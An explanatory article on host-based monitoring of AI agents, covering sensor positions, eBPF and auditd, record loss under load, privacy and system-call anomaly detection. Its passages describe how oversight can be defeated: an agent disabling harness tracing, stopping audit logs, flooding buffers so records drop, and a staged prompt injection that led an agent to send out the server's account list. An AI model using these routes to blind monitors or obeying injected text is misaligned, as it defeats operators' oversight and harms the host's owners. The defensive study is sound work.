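# Monitoring deployed AI agents from the host: sensors, anomaly detection and falsified telemetry

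## What does it mean to monitor an AI agent from the host?

Host monitoring of an AI agent means recording what the agent does to the computer it works on, at the level of the operating system, and checking the records for signs of trouble. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that its output becomes actions such as changing files, starting programs and opening connections. The host is the physical or virtual machine on which those actions run. A small component on or around the host, called the sensor, records events and sends them as a stream of telemetry to the analyser, a program that checks them and usually runs on another machine. Security engineers developed this arrangement from the 1980s onward to catch intruders and dishonest users, and called it host-based intrusion detection.

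Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that an AI agent can damage the host directly if it errs or somebody subverts it, and that the same request leads to a different set of system actions on each run. Inspecting the agent before it starts therefore tells an operator fairly little about what it will do, so somebody has to watch its actions.

### The parts of an agent

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The model turns text into text. The harness is the program around it that assembles the prompt, runs the loop, carries out the model's requests, enforces permissions and keeps the history. (Researchers also use "harness" for software that puts an agent through a benchmark.) Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of Python and a single tool, the command shell bash, yet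 its self-reported scores on a standard bug-fixing benchmark fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Anthropic's Claude Code, by comparison, has 43 tools. For a monitor, a list of an agent's tools is a poor guide to what the agent can do, because a shell alone lets it start any program that its user account may start.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own." It emits a structured request, the tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. Other code carries out the request and returns the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next output from the longer text. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, where one user request can lead to many rounds of model output and tool calls before a closing message reports, for example, that a file now exists.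 That message is generated text and doesn't prove that the file exists, but a sensor on the host can record whether it does.

Take a coding agent on a company server, which a developer has asked to repair a failing test. The agent has read the test and edited one source file, and the next step is to run the test again. That single step exists in four forms:

- **A prompt.** The harness sends the model the developer's request, the text of the files read so far, the edit and the list of available tools.
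- **A tool call.** The model returns a request to use the shell, with a command that runs one test file.
- **A set of processes.** The harness starts a shell, and the shell starts a Python interpreter, which opens the test, the edited source file and a large number of library files, then exits with a code for success or failure.
- **A network connection.** An encrypted connection between the harness and the model's provider carries the prompt out and the tool call back. If the test talks to a database, the Python process opens a connection of its own.

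Programs open files, start processes and make connections by asking the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Each request is a system call, and most host telemetry comes from recording these calls. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the task of finding and fixing a bug in a login module into calls that open files, start a compiler and start Python.

The prompt and the tool call contain the purpose of an agent's step, while the processes and connections are its effects. A monitor needs both, because a log kept inside the harness may show a successful call to "execute script" but not what the script then did. Zheng and colleagues note that one shell command is enough to escape monitoring at that level. A log of system calls shows the effects without the purpose, and an agent writing a data-analysis script produces much the same events as a compromised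 agent writing a malicious one.

A sensor in the kernel also keeps working through harness updates that would break a monitor built into the harness, because the system-call interface changes far more slowly than harness code. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how harness updates affect coding agents, reports that harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models. An update can change the available tools or the way the loop ends while the model stays the same. The analyser may still need updating, because its baseline of normal behaviour will be out of date if the update changes what the agent does.

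### Which effects pass through the host

Everything an agent does to local files and processes has to go through the host's kernel, as does every connection the host opens. Zheng and colleagues conclude that kernel-level monitoring leaves no system action unobserved. That is right in principle for actions on the host, but some of an agent's actions happen elsewhere.

Tools differ in where their code runs. Anthropic classes the shell and the text editor as client tools, which run on the application developer's side. Its server tools run on Anthropic's machines, and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists web search, retrieval of whole pages and PDF documents, and Python and shell code run in an isolated container. A model can also reach remote services through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to outside tools, without a client program on the user's side. If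 the coding agent tests its fix in the provider's container, the test starts no process and opens no file on the company's server, which carries only the usual encrypted exchange with the provider.

Many actions start on the host but take effect elsewhere. The coding agent might run a command that merges its fix into a repository on a hosting service, or one that deletes a database at a cloud provider. A sensor can record the process, the remote address and perhaps the full command line. The merge or deletion happens inside the remote service, and only that service's logs hold the details. If the agent sends its request through a general-purpose script instead of a named command, reading a record and deleting it may leave nearly identical traces on the host.

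The value of host monitoring depends on how much of its work the agent does on the host. Coding agents do a large share of their work there because, according to OpenAI, their main output is often code that they write or edit on the user's machine. An agent that books travel through other companies' web services leaves little on its host except a list of connections.

### Why the sensor and the analyser are separate

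*A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) describes every intrusion detection system as collecting data, converting it into selected features and passing those to a decision engine. All of this can run on one machine. The split design keeps collection on the host and moves the decision elsewhere, for reasons of load, comparison and safety.

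The most obvious objection to monitoring from the host is the load it puts on the machine. Vigna and Kruegel (2005), in *Host-Based Intrusion Detection*, count this slowdown as one of the two major disadvantages of the approach. Its size depends on the analysis. Canzanese, Kam and Mancoridis (2011), in *Inoculation Against Malware Infection Using Kernel-level Software Sensors*, placed 282 sensors in the Windows XP kernel, each counting the calls per second to one system function, and measured a slowdown of between 0.4% and 1.8% across four benchmark tests. That figure includes their detector, which computed little more than a weighted sum of the counts, so a simple judgement adds almost no load to the host. Load becomes a serious objection when the analysis is heavier, as when Zheng and colleagues use a second language model to read their traces.

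Comparing hosts matters because an attack that spans several machines may look harmless on each one. Vigna and Kruegel's solution is to collect records from many host sensors in one place, and they name DIDS, a system from 1991, as one of the first to do so. In the running example, the coding agent's test run might contact an address that this server has never contacted before. An analyser with records from two hundred servers can check whether only this agent contacted the address or every coding agent in the company began contacting it that morning, which would suggest a software update. This requires dedicated infrastructure and a large, often sensitive, store of data about what people and programs do on their machines.

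The safety argument for analysing telemetry off the host is that an adversary who takes over the host should not be able to alter the verdict. Vigna and Kruegel write that a process with administrator privileges can change any aspect of the system, including the kernel configuration, and can switch off a detection system that runs there. Canzanese and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own design, in which the sensors and detector share the machine with the malware. A remote analyser avoids part of the problem, because an intruder on the host can neither edit its conclusions nor recall records that have already been sent. But the sensor is still on the host, or at least depends on it, so an intruder may be able to falsify new records, and even flawless analysis of false records will produce a wrong verdict.

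### Its origins in intrusion detection

Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues date the field to 1972, when James Anderson wrote a report for the United States Air Force on the need to detect security breaches. For years the work was manual. The *NIDES Final Report*, on a detection system built at the research institute SRI, describes security officers who read through stacks of printed audit data, most of it irrelevant to security, and could spot only a few obvious patterns. In 1980 Anderson proposed automating the search for abnormal behaviour, and by 1985 Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann had developed a real-time system based on rules that experts wrote.

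Denning's paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) gave the field its general framework. She hypothesised that exploiting a weakness in a system requires using the system abnormally, so abnormal use is evidence of a violation. The model has subjects, such as users and the processes that act for them, and objects, such as files, programs and devices. Each audit record contains the subject, its action and the object, along with any error, the resources used and the time. A profile is a statistical summary of how a subject normally behaves towards an object. When new activity departs far enough from a profile, the system writes an anomaly record containing the event, the time and the profile. Activity rules then determine what the system does next, such as updating the profile or alerting a security officer.

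The subject in this scheme need not be a person. For the coding agent, a profile might cover which directories its processes read during a test run, and a read of the server's file of user accounts would produce an anomaly record. The hypothesis behind the scheme is harder to apply to an agent. Denning could expect a clerk or an accounting program to behave roughly the same from day to day, but an agent may take a new route to the same result every time, even when nobody is exploiting anything.

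Network monitoring remains the main alternative to host monitoring. A network-based system reads traffic from a separate device, so it can cover many machines without slowing them, and an intruder on one of those machines will find it much harder to interfere with. But it has to reconstruct what happens inside the machines from packets, and it cannot read encrypted traffic without the keys. A host-based system can identify which process took an action, which makes it possible to stop that process and leave the others running. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues describe a trade-off between visibility and isolation, in which host sensors have excellent visibility but poor isolation and network sensors have the reverse. For AI agents, this trade-off favours the host, because a network device next to the company's server would record a steady encrypted conversation with a model provider but none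 of the file edits or test runs.

The other long-standing choice is what the analyser looks for. A signature describes a known bad pattern. In one example from Vigna and Kruegel, an ordinary user creates a login-permission file in someone else's directory, and the login program later reads it. Signatures raise few false alarms but miss attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection flags departures from a baseline, a model of normal behaviour, so it can catch new attacks. However, it raises more false alarms, and if an attack is already under way while the system learns its baseline, the system will treat that attack as normal. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues found that signature systems were dominant in practice. The *NIDES Final Report* assigns explicit rules to known weaknesses, where they are more efficient, and statistics to the rest.

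An experiment by Canzanese and colleagues showed how much a model of normal behaviour depends on the workload. Their detector, trained on both clean and infected machines, caught 98.9% of infected samples on a web server with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. When the workload was ordinary office software instead, the same detector classified almost every clean sample as infected. Retraining it on the new workload restored its performance, but a detector trained on both workloads did worse than one trained on either alone. A coding agent can switch between tasks that differ about as much as these two workloads within an afternoon.

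An operator can also specify in advance what a program may do and treat everything else as a violation. Vigna and Kruegel judge this specification-based method very good when the policy is complete and accurate, but say such a policy is hard to write for realistic software. Writing one is even harder for a coding agent, because its job includes running whatever program helps.

### Error, deception and interference

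Trouble with an agent can have quite different causes, and a monitor that copes with one may fail on another.

The agent may simply make a mistake. Zheng and colleagues built a research agent that called a web search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error, and kept repeating the same call. On the company server, the coding agent might delete the failing test or clear out a directory that another team needs. No one is attacking or hiding anything in these cases. The telemetry is accurate, but it is hard to tell a bad action from an odd but useful one.

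The agent may also be following someone else's instructions. A model receives the developer's request and the contents of a web page as text in the same prompt, and it may treat a sentence in the page as a command. In a prompt injection attack, someone places such text where an agent will read it, which requires no account on the host. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent was told to download and build a program. The program's README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions to read the server's list of user accounts and send it to an outside machine, supposedly as a step in the build. The agent followed them. The telemetry is accurate here as well. Every process ran under the agent's own account, with permissions the company had granted, so a check for unauthorised access would have found nothing. The second language model, which read prompts and system events together,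 flagged the trace because the actions did not fit the stated task. This was one staged case, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed.

An intruder who gains administrator rights on the server can stop the sensor or alter what it reports. Vigna and Kruegel describe rootkits, software kits for hiding an intrusion, which replace the system's own auditing programs with versions that leave out the intruder's files and processes. An agent with the same rights could do comparable damage because injected text directed it to, because the model pursued some aim of its own, or by accident, for example by stopping an unfamiliar background process to free memory for a test run. After any such change, an analyser can still receive plausible records, and improving its model of normal behaviour will not help if those records are false.

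## Where can the sensor sit, and what does each position cost?

How easily somebody can falsify an agent's telemetry depends largely on where the sensor sits. A sensor inside the harness is part of the program whose activity it reports. A sensor on separate hardware shares almost nothing with the agent, but it may have to reconstruct the agent's actions from the host's memory. The positions in between are the operating system's audit service, small programs attached to points in the kernel, and software beneath the operating system that runs the whole host as a virtual machine. Moving the sensor farther from the agent generally makes it harder to tamper with, but also makes its records harder to interpret.

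| Position | What it records | Who could alter or stop it | What it slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Prompts, model output, tool calls and their results | Anyone who controls the harness, including an agent that can edit the harness's files | Almost nothing |
| Audit service (Linux auditd) | System calls by every program on the host | Anyone with administrator rights on the host | Every program that makes many recorded calls, severely at full detail |
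| Kernel hooks (eBPF) | System calls and other kernel events | Anyone with administrator rights on the host | The same programs, but only by a few per cent in good designs |
| Beneath the operating system | The virtual machine's memory and processor state | Whoever controls the layer beneath; an intruder in the host's kernel can still mislead it | Virtual machines that share the same processors |
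| Separate hardware | Host memory, or event records fetched from it | Whoever controls the device; an intruder in the host's kernel can still mislead it | Very little on the host, but each server needs the device |

### Inside the harness

The harness already handles every prompt, tool call and result, so a developer can record them there with little effort. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, describes a piece of work as a trace of nested spans. Each span covers one operation and holds its name, its start and end times, and any details the developer chose to attach. For the coding agent repairing a failing test, one trace would cover the developer's whole request, with a span for each model call and each tool call. The span for the test run might hold the command and the exit code. A step can take seconds and produces only a handful of spans, so the load on the host is negligible.

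The trace stops at the tool call, so it leaves out the several hundred files the Python process may open during the test run. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trace can also miss background child processes.

A harness trace is also a report by the program under observation. If the coding agent can write to the folder that holds the harness's settings, it could switch tracing off with one edit, by accident or on purpose. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for checking agents' actions before they run, treats the harness and model together as potentially compromised because they process text from untrusted sources. That assumption is right for catching prompt injection, but harness traces are still worth collecting because they are usually accurate when an agent simply makes a mistake, and no other sensor position captures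 the agent's purpose as easily.

The harness is also a convenient place to stop an action. Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute and that many of the effects are permanent, so a check before the call can prevent damage that a log would only record. One of Errico's proposed designs puts the check in a gateway, a separate program that tool calls pass through. The gateway's log would be harder for an agent to edit than the harness's. But the gateway, like the harness, would handle the test run as a single request, and it would have no record of the processes the run starts.

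### The operating system's audit service

Linux has long had its own audit service, auditd. Red Hat developed it to meet the requirements of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. An administrator writes rules that name the system calls or files to monitor. When any process makes a matching call, including a script that bypasses the harness, the kernel creates a record and passes it to a background program, which writes it to a log.

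The rules determine how much the log contains. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) logs 80 system calls to give enough detail to trace how data moves between files and programs. These calls cover reads and writes, new processes, network connections, and changes to file names and permissions. The log holds every argument to these calls except the data itself. If the test run reads a settings file, the log will show which process read it and how many bytes it received, but not the text.

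At that level of detail, auditd slows programs severely. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, a script that repeatedly starts a small program took about five times as long with auditd running, and a simulated mail server, which creates and deletes many files, took about eight times as long. They suspect that auditd's developers never meant it to log system calls continuously. A company that recorded only logins and program starts would see far less slowdown.

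Microsoft has moved its Linux security product, Defender for Endpoint, from auditd to eBPF for supplementary event data. Microsoft mentions several problems with auditd: excess log entries, the overhead of monitoring file reads and opens, and conflicts between applications over system-wide rules. An operator who installs an agent monitor on a server that already has a security product could run into the same conflicts.

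Changing the audit rules or stopping the service takes administrator rights, so the easiest way to protect an auditd sensor is to run the coding agent under an ordinary account. If the company gives the agent administrator rights so that it can install packages, the agent can also switch off the log.

### How an eBPF sensor works

eBPF lets a privileged user add small programs to a running Linux kernel without changing the kernel's source code. Sekar and colleagues stress the practical value of this, since the operators of production servers are reluctant to install modified kernels. Suppose the company wants to record every file that the coding agent's processes open.

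1. A developer writes a short program, called a probe, in a restricted form of the C language and compiles it into eBPF's own instruction set. A privileged program on the host then asks the kernel to load it.
2. Part of the kernel called the verifier examines the probe before it can run. The verifier rejects any probe for which it cannot establish that every memory access is valid and that the code will finish. The limits are tight, with only 512 bytes of working memory on the stack. The kernel then usually translates an accepted probe into native machine code.
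3. The loading program attaches the probe to a hook, a point in the kernel where the probe will run. System calls have hooks at entry, where the arguments are available, and at exit, where the result is. Cui and colleagues use exit hooks for file operations so that their sensor ignores attempts the kernel refused, although a security analyst may well want to know about those too.
4. When the test run opens a file, the kernel reaches the hook and runs the probe. The probe checks the process against a map, a table that keeps its contents between runs. Here the map lists the harness and all its descendants. If the process isn't in the table, the probe ends and no record leaves the kernel.
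5. If there is a match, the probe writes a record into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the kernel shares with an ordinary program. The record might contain the time, process, file name and result.
6. The ordinary program, known as the user-space reader, takes records from the buffer and stores them or sends them to the analyser.

Most of the avoidable overhead comes from the handover in the last two steps. On a 12-core machine, Sekar and colleagues measured about 0.8 microseconds to put a message on the ring buffer and 2.9 microseconds to wake the reader. A sensor that does both for every system call takes 3.7 microseconds per call and can handle a few hundred thousand calls a second, while programs that use all the cores can make millions.

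Their system, eAudit, does both less often. Each processor core collects 100 records in a small buffer of its own before it puts them on the ring buffer as a single message, and the kernel wakes the reader once every eight messages. With *p* records per message and *w* messages per wake-up, the cost of the handover for each call falls to

$$\frac{t_q}{p} + \frac{t_s}{w \cdot p} = \frac{0.8}{100} + \frac{2.9}{800} \approx 0.012 \text{ microseconds}$$

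where *t_q* is the time to queue a message and *t_s* the time to wake the reader.

Larger batches leave more records waiting in memory, where an intruder who gains administrator rights can destroy them by stopping the sensor. With *N* cores, the number waiting can reach (*N* + *w*) × *p*, or 2,000 on this machine. Sekar and colleagues minimised the product of the handover time and the number of waiting records, which gives *w* = √(*N* × *t_s* / *t_q*), or between 6 and 7 here. They chose 8 because the product barely changes between 5 and 10. eAudit immediately sends records of the calls that matter most in an attack, such as starting a program or changing a process's privileges.

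In tests, auditd typically had about 80,000 records waiting. eAudit had several hundred in the single-core tests, of which two to eleven were in the most critical group. An intruder would therefore have few records to destroy, provided eAudit's reader sends them to another machine, but the prototype wrote them to a local file.

eBPF doesn't protect the sensor from an administrator. Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel, the verifier and the program that loads their probes are all trustworthy, and they say plainly that eBPF's checks are not an absolute security boundary. The checks protect the kernel from a faulty probe.

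### Beneath the operating system and on separate hardware

In 2003, Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum proposed a way around this weakness, which they called virtual machine introspection. To address the trade-off between a host sensor's better view and a network sensor's better isolation, they proposed running the host as a virtual machine and putting the detector in the hypervisor, the software that shares one physical computer among several virtual machines. A hypervisor can inspect all of a virtual machine's memory, and an intruder inside the virtual machine would have to break out of it to reach the detector.

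Introspection isolates the detector from the system it monitors, but gives it a poorer view of that system. A sensor in the kernel receives events identifying which process opened which file. Introspection starts from raw memory, so the detector needs to know how that version of the operating system lays out its process list before it can find the Python interpreter. A kernel update can change that layout. Although the detector itself stays safe, an intruder who controls the kernel can mislead it by altering the list so that a running process no longer appears.

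A detector that inspects memory at intervals can miss a process that starts and finishes between two inspections, such as a short test run by the coding agent. Inspecting more often takes more processor time. *BlueGuard* (2025) describes existing introspection systems as either slow or competing with the virtual machines for the same processors. These systems also cannot inspect the hypervisor itself or a server that runs without one.

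*BlueGuard* moves monitoring to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors. The card is physically separate from the host's processors and reads the host's memory directly, so it also works on servers without a hypervisor. In tests on an NVIDIA card, the system detected changes 4.3 times faster than earlier work and monitored tens of virtual machines at once without hindering the host. It can also cut an infected machine off from the network.

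NVIDIA offers a service of this kind called DOCA Argus. According to NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation*, it reports file activity and the network connections of each process. It requires a recent NVIDIA card and supports only Linux hosts, and NVIDIA has tested it with only one family of hypervisors. NVIDIA also claims the design has zero overhead, but this would need an independent test.

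The card can fetch event records from the host instead of reconstructing events from memory, so no program on the host has to send them. *DPUaudit* (2025), which uses this design, reports near-zero runtime overhead and says it avoids the heavy software protection that a sender would need. But the host still produces the records, so an intruder who controls its kernel could presumably stop it from doing so.

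In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022) use a dedicated audit device to protect log entries soon after the host creates them. They explain that existing systems often wait tens of seconds and protect entries in batches, because securing each one immediately would slow the host too much. According to Sekar and colleagues, HARDLOG secures the entries for the most critical calls before those calls go ahead, and the rest within a short fixed delay, but it requires substantial kernel changes in addition to the device.

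Later designs have therefore eased but not removed the trade-off that Garfinkel and Rosenblum described. Separate hardware puts the detector and the finished records out of the intruder's reach and reduces the load on the host's processors, but it still depends on the host's kernel for accurate information about what is running. For a coding agent with an ordinary account, an eBPF sensor and a remote analyser are probably enough, because the agent cannot alter the kernel without first gaining more privileges. The case for separate hardware is stronger when the agent runs as an administrator.

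### How much data a sensor produces

Suppose the company's server generates 20,000 events a second and each record takes 200 bytes. That is 4 MB a second, or about 346 GB a day. Two hundred such servers would generate about 69 TB a day. If the coding agent accounts for 2% of the events and the sensor keeps only those, one server sends about 7 GB a day and all two hundred send about 1.4 TB.

The size of each record matters almost as much as the number of events. On the mail-server test, Sekar and colleagues measured an average of 850 bytes per record for auditd, 175 for the open-source monitoring tool Sysdig and 17 for eAudit. At 20,000 events a second, that is about 1.5 TB, 302 GB and 29 GB a day. eAudit uses one byte for the type of call, stores small numbers in small fields and records only the part of the timestamp that has changed. All three logs contain the same information about each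 call, so much of the saving comes from compact encoding.

A filter that keeps only events from the harness's descendant processes will miss anything the agent causes through other processes. Bao and colleagues tested a case in which an agent added an entry to the system's list of scheduled jobs. The scheduler later ran the job as its own child process, so a filter based on descent would have kept the change to the list and dropped everything the job did. The same could happen without an attack if the coding agent asked a build service that was already running to compile the code.

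The discarded 98% may also include the cause of the agent's behaviour. If another program changed the project's README an hour before the agent read it, an investigator would need a record of that change to explain what followed, even though it is not part of the agent's activity. The analyser also cannot check whether other programs on the server contact the same unusual address.

An operator can filter by type of event instead. Reads, writes, opens and closes make up the overwhelming majority of recorded calls, so dropping them saves the most space. Sekar and colleagues mention Sysmon for Linux, a Microsoft tool that records a small set of events, including process starts and network connections. From its log, an analyst could tell that the agent's process contacted an outside machine, but not which files it had read beforehand.

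Some methods discard events classified as harmless, and a misclassification can remove a step of an attack. Others remove only redundant records, such as repeated reads that add no new link between a file and a process. Sekar and colleagues report that one such method halves the volume, and that their own earlier method produces logs about a quarter of that size while preserving the results of an investigation. These reductions happen after collection, so they save storage but do not relieve an overloaded sensor.

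A reasonable compromise would be to send the agent's events to the analyser and keep the full stream on the server for a few days. At the rates above, a week of the full stream takes up about 2.4 TB before compression. But anyone who takes over the server can delete the local copy.

### What happens when the sensor falls behind

If events arrive faster than the reader can process them, the buffer fills and the sensor must either drop records or make programs wait for space. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied both responses in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*. They call a program that generates events too quickly a super producer. Such a program needs no administrator rights. This is partly an everyday problem for the coding agent, because searching a large code repository or running its full test suite produces a burst of system calls.

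Jiang and colleagues found that, under a deliberately heavy load, Sysdig lost about a third of its records on a single-core machine and more than 98% on a 32-core machine. The loss grows with the number of cores because every core adds events, while a single collector thread has to process them all. LTTng, another Linux tracing tool, lost no records on one core and between 60% and 72% on 32 cores.

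When one program causes an overload, the sensor can lose records of other programs. In 120 trials, Jiang and colleagues ran two web applications on one server, put one under heavy load and simulated a break-in at the other. Sysdig and auditd recorded nothing about the intruder's connection in any trial, and LTTng missed it in 107. An analyser would have had no record of the missed connections to judge. Fixed limits on each application's processor time barely helped, because the busy application stayed within its limit while its records crowded out the other's.

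A sensor designed not to drop records slows the workload instead. Jiang and colleagues built versions of Sysdig that either used more processor time or made programs wait. Designs of this kind slowed ordinary applications by up to 59.1% on average when something else on the machine was generating a flood of events. On a shared server, the coding agent's test run could therefore slow an unrelated customer database.

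The published results for auditd seem to conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that it dropped nearly everything once the load reached 1% of the maximum they could generate, while Sekar and colleagues found that it lost nothing and slowed the programs down instead. Both may be right, because auditd's queue length and the time a program may wait for space in the queue are adjustable, and the two groups used very different loads. Jiang and colleagues kept every core busy on machines with up to 32 cores, while Sekar and colleagues ran single-threaded programs on a two-core processor. An operator can't tell from either result how a particular server will behave and would have to test it under its own peak load.

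Jiang and colleagues' remedy, NoDrop, gives every thread (a single line of execution within a program) its own buffer. When the buffer is full, the kernel pauses the thread and uses that thread's share of processor time to process the records. A program that floods the system with events therefore slows only itself. In the tests, NoDrop lost no records and captured the break-in in all 120 trials. It slowed applications by an average of 6.58% compared with a machine without monitoring. This seems a fair way to divide the overhead of monitoring an AI agent, since a burst of activity by the agent would delay only the agent.

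Mao, Ujcich and Ma (2025), in *No Provenance Left Behind*, argue that NoDrop is hard to deploy because it depends on a memory-protection feature of Intel processors, and because its method of pausing threads can cause deadlocks or crash the machine on current mainstream kernels. They instead changed the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which process runs next. Their scheduler, Venus, gives the sensor's reader enough processor time and holds back programs that produce events too quickly. A small neural network adjusts the balance between the two. They observed no event loss with Venus in settings where other schedulers lost between 39% and 98% of events, but they acknowledge that this is an experimental result and not a guarantee.

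eAudit comes closest to avoiding the choice between loss and delay with ordinary hardware and an unmodified kernel. It lost nothing on any of seven workloads, including one that made 17 million system calls a second across 12 cores. Sysdig lost more than 95% in the worst case. The comparison flatters eAudit a little as far as coding agents go, because Sysdig lost hardly anything while compiling the Linux kernel, which is closer to a coding agent's heavy work than a stress test is.

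eAudit's overhead depends on how it is measured. On two workloads, it used 4% to 5% as much processor time as the workload itself. Across all seven workloads, it increased running time by about 18% on average, or 5.8% without the three designed to make as many calls as possible. AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden, three eBPF monitors for AI agents, added between 0.2% and 8% overhead in published tests. Sekar and colleagues warn that machines with more than a dozen cores may need further changes. Mao and colleagues add that eAudit's buffers can still overflow if the scheduler gives their reader too little time.

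Any sensor can lose records, so it should report how many it has lost. Without that count, an analyser cannot distinguish inactivity from missing data. Bao and colleagues' sensor marks captured messages that are incomplete, and a sensor for system calls can send a running count of dropped events.

### The sensor as a risk

A sensor that can observe every process needs extensive privileges, so its own faults can do more damage than the behaviour it is meant to detect. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its sensor on Windows machines. Part of that sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, so when it read past the end of its input data while processing the file, the whole machine crashed. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines, banks and hospitals lost service, and Microsoft estimated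 that the fault affected 8.5 million devices.

The file contained detection settings and no new program code, and CrowdStrike had sent it out without the gradual release that a new sensor version would have had. A company that monitors its agents from the kernel will want to update its detection rules often, because harnesses and models keep changing. It should test those updates on a few servers first.

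eBPF's verifier guards against this kind of fault, since it is meant to reject a probe that might read invalid memory. It cannot judge whether a probe's decisions are sensible. Some hooks let a probe refuse an operation as well as record it, and a badly written rule there could stop legitimate programs from opening their files. Sekar and colleagues think this is a likely reason why Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, leaves those hooks disabled for eBPF.

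Some measures that make a sensor more reliable also give it more privileges. NoDrop runs its record-processing code inside the memory of the monitored program. While that code runs, NoDrop lifts the program's resource limits and turns off the filter that restricts its system calls. Jiang and colleagues added several protections to stop the program from exploiting this, but a flaw in them could let an agent escape its sandbox. With DOCA Argus, the risk is on the card, because the service must run in a privileged mode that lets it read all of the host's memory.

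Even a sensor that works perfectly creates a privacy problem. Bao and colleagues' sensor copies prompts and responses just before the host encrypts them and just after it decrypts them, up to about 128 KiB at a time. For the coding agent, these messages include the developer's instructions and the text of every file the agent has read. If a file contains a database password, the analyser receives that too. Zheng and colleagues' design passes its traces to a second language model, so if another company hosts that model, the password leaves the organisation.

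Leaving out the prompts reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Sysdig keeps up to 80 bytes of the data in each read or write, enough to hold many passwords and access keys. eAudit leaves that data out, but when a program starts, it records the command line and up to 32 arguments and environment variables (named settings passed to the program at launch). Developers often store access keys in these settings. NVIDIA states that DOCA Argus does not violate privacy because it takes information only from the kernel's own data structures, but the card can access much more memory than the software reads.

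An operator can remove recognisable passwords and keys on the host before the records leave it. This adds work to a privileged program and will miss secrets in an unfamiliar format. It can also remove evidence, since an analyst may need to know exactly which key an agent sent to an outside machine. Replacing each secret with a keyed hash, a fixed code that nobody can compute without a separate key, would let the analyst match repeated appearances of a secret without being able to read it. For the coding agent, the company could send event records continuously and store the full prompts separately for a short period, opening them only to investigate an alert.

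## How does the analyser tell abnormal behaviour from normal?

An anomaly detector compares new telemetry with a baseline and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Its designer has to choose what to compare, such as the order of a program's system calls, the arguments of each call, or the links between processes and files. Setting the threshold is often harder, because a busy host produces so many events that even a very low false-alarm rate can produce enough false alarms to hide the real ones.

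### Short sequences of system calls

Early detectors mostly profiled users, whose habits can change a lot from week to week. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues proposed profiling programs instead. *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, a draft of work that Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji published in 1998, refined the method. They monitored programs that run with special privileges, because each does a narrow job that rarely changes and because an intruder who takes one over gains its privileges.

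To build the baseline, the detector slides a window of *k* calls along the record of each normal run and stores every distinct window. It ignores the arguments and the timing. (The 1996 version stored pairs of calls a short distance apart instead of whole windows.)

Suppose that *k* is 3 and a program's normal run consists of seven calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, close. (The call mmap makes a file available in memory.) The baseline then holds five windows:

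- open, read, mmap
- read, mmap, mmap
- mmap, mmap, open
- mmap, open, read
- open, read, close

In a new run, the fourth call is different: open, read, mmap, open, open, read, close. The detector compares each new window with the stored ones and counts the positions where they differ, a number called the Hamming distance.

| Window in the new run | A closest stored window | Distance |
|---|---|---|
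| open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | 0 |
| read, mmap, open | read, mmap, mmap | 1 |
| mmap, open, open | mmap, open, read | 1 |
| open, open, read | mmap, open, read | 1 |
| open, read, close | open, read, close | 0 |

Three of the five windows are new. The score for the whole run is the largest of these smallest distances, divided by the window length:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{k}\,\max_i\,\min_j\, d(i,j) = \frac{1}{3}$$

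where *i* ranges over the new windows and *j* over the stored ones. Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred this score to a count of new windows because the count keeps growing in a program that never stops running.

The method can work only if ordinary use produces a limited set of windows, because otherwise nothing would look abnormal. To check this, the researchers sent 112 test messages through the mail server sendmail and recorded more than 1.5 million calls. The record contained just 1,318 distinct windows of ten calls, out of the roughly 10<sup>17</sup> that its 53 kinds of call could form. The 1,318 windows took up about 9 KB.

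Most successful attacks on a printing program, a file-transfer server and sendmail scored between 0.5 and 0.7. One run of one attack scored only 0.2, and about 1% of its windows were new. That attack could not be detected with windows shorter than six calls, but lengthening them from six calls to 30 made little difference. Failed attacks and mail-forwarding loops scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

Those tests could not produce false alarms, because the baseline included every normal variation the researchers had tried. For a more realistic figure, they recorded the printing program in everyday use on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for two weeks. With a baseline of 700 print jobs, the detector raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day, and doubling the baseline halved that rate. The evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers one program and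 one known attack, and the researchers had set the threshold low enough to catch that attack.

The false alarms that the researchers investigated all had unusual causes. In one, the file through which the program contacts the print service did not exist. In another, a print job was so large that the disk ran out of space for the log. The detector correctly flagged these events as abnormal, but they were not attacks.

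Baselines also transfer poorly between sites. When the researchers recorded the same program at their own university, only 141 windows of six calls appeared in both baselines, 40% of one and 29% of the other. Detection of the attack was still almost identical with either baseline, so a site may need its own baseline even if the attacks look the same everywhere.

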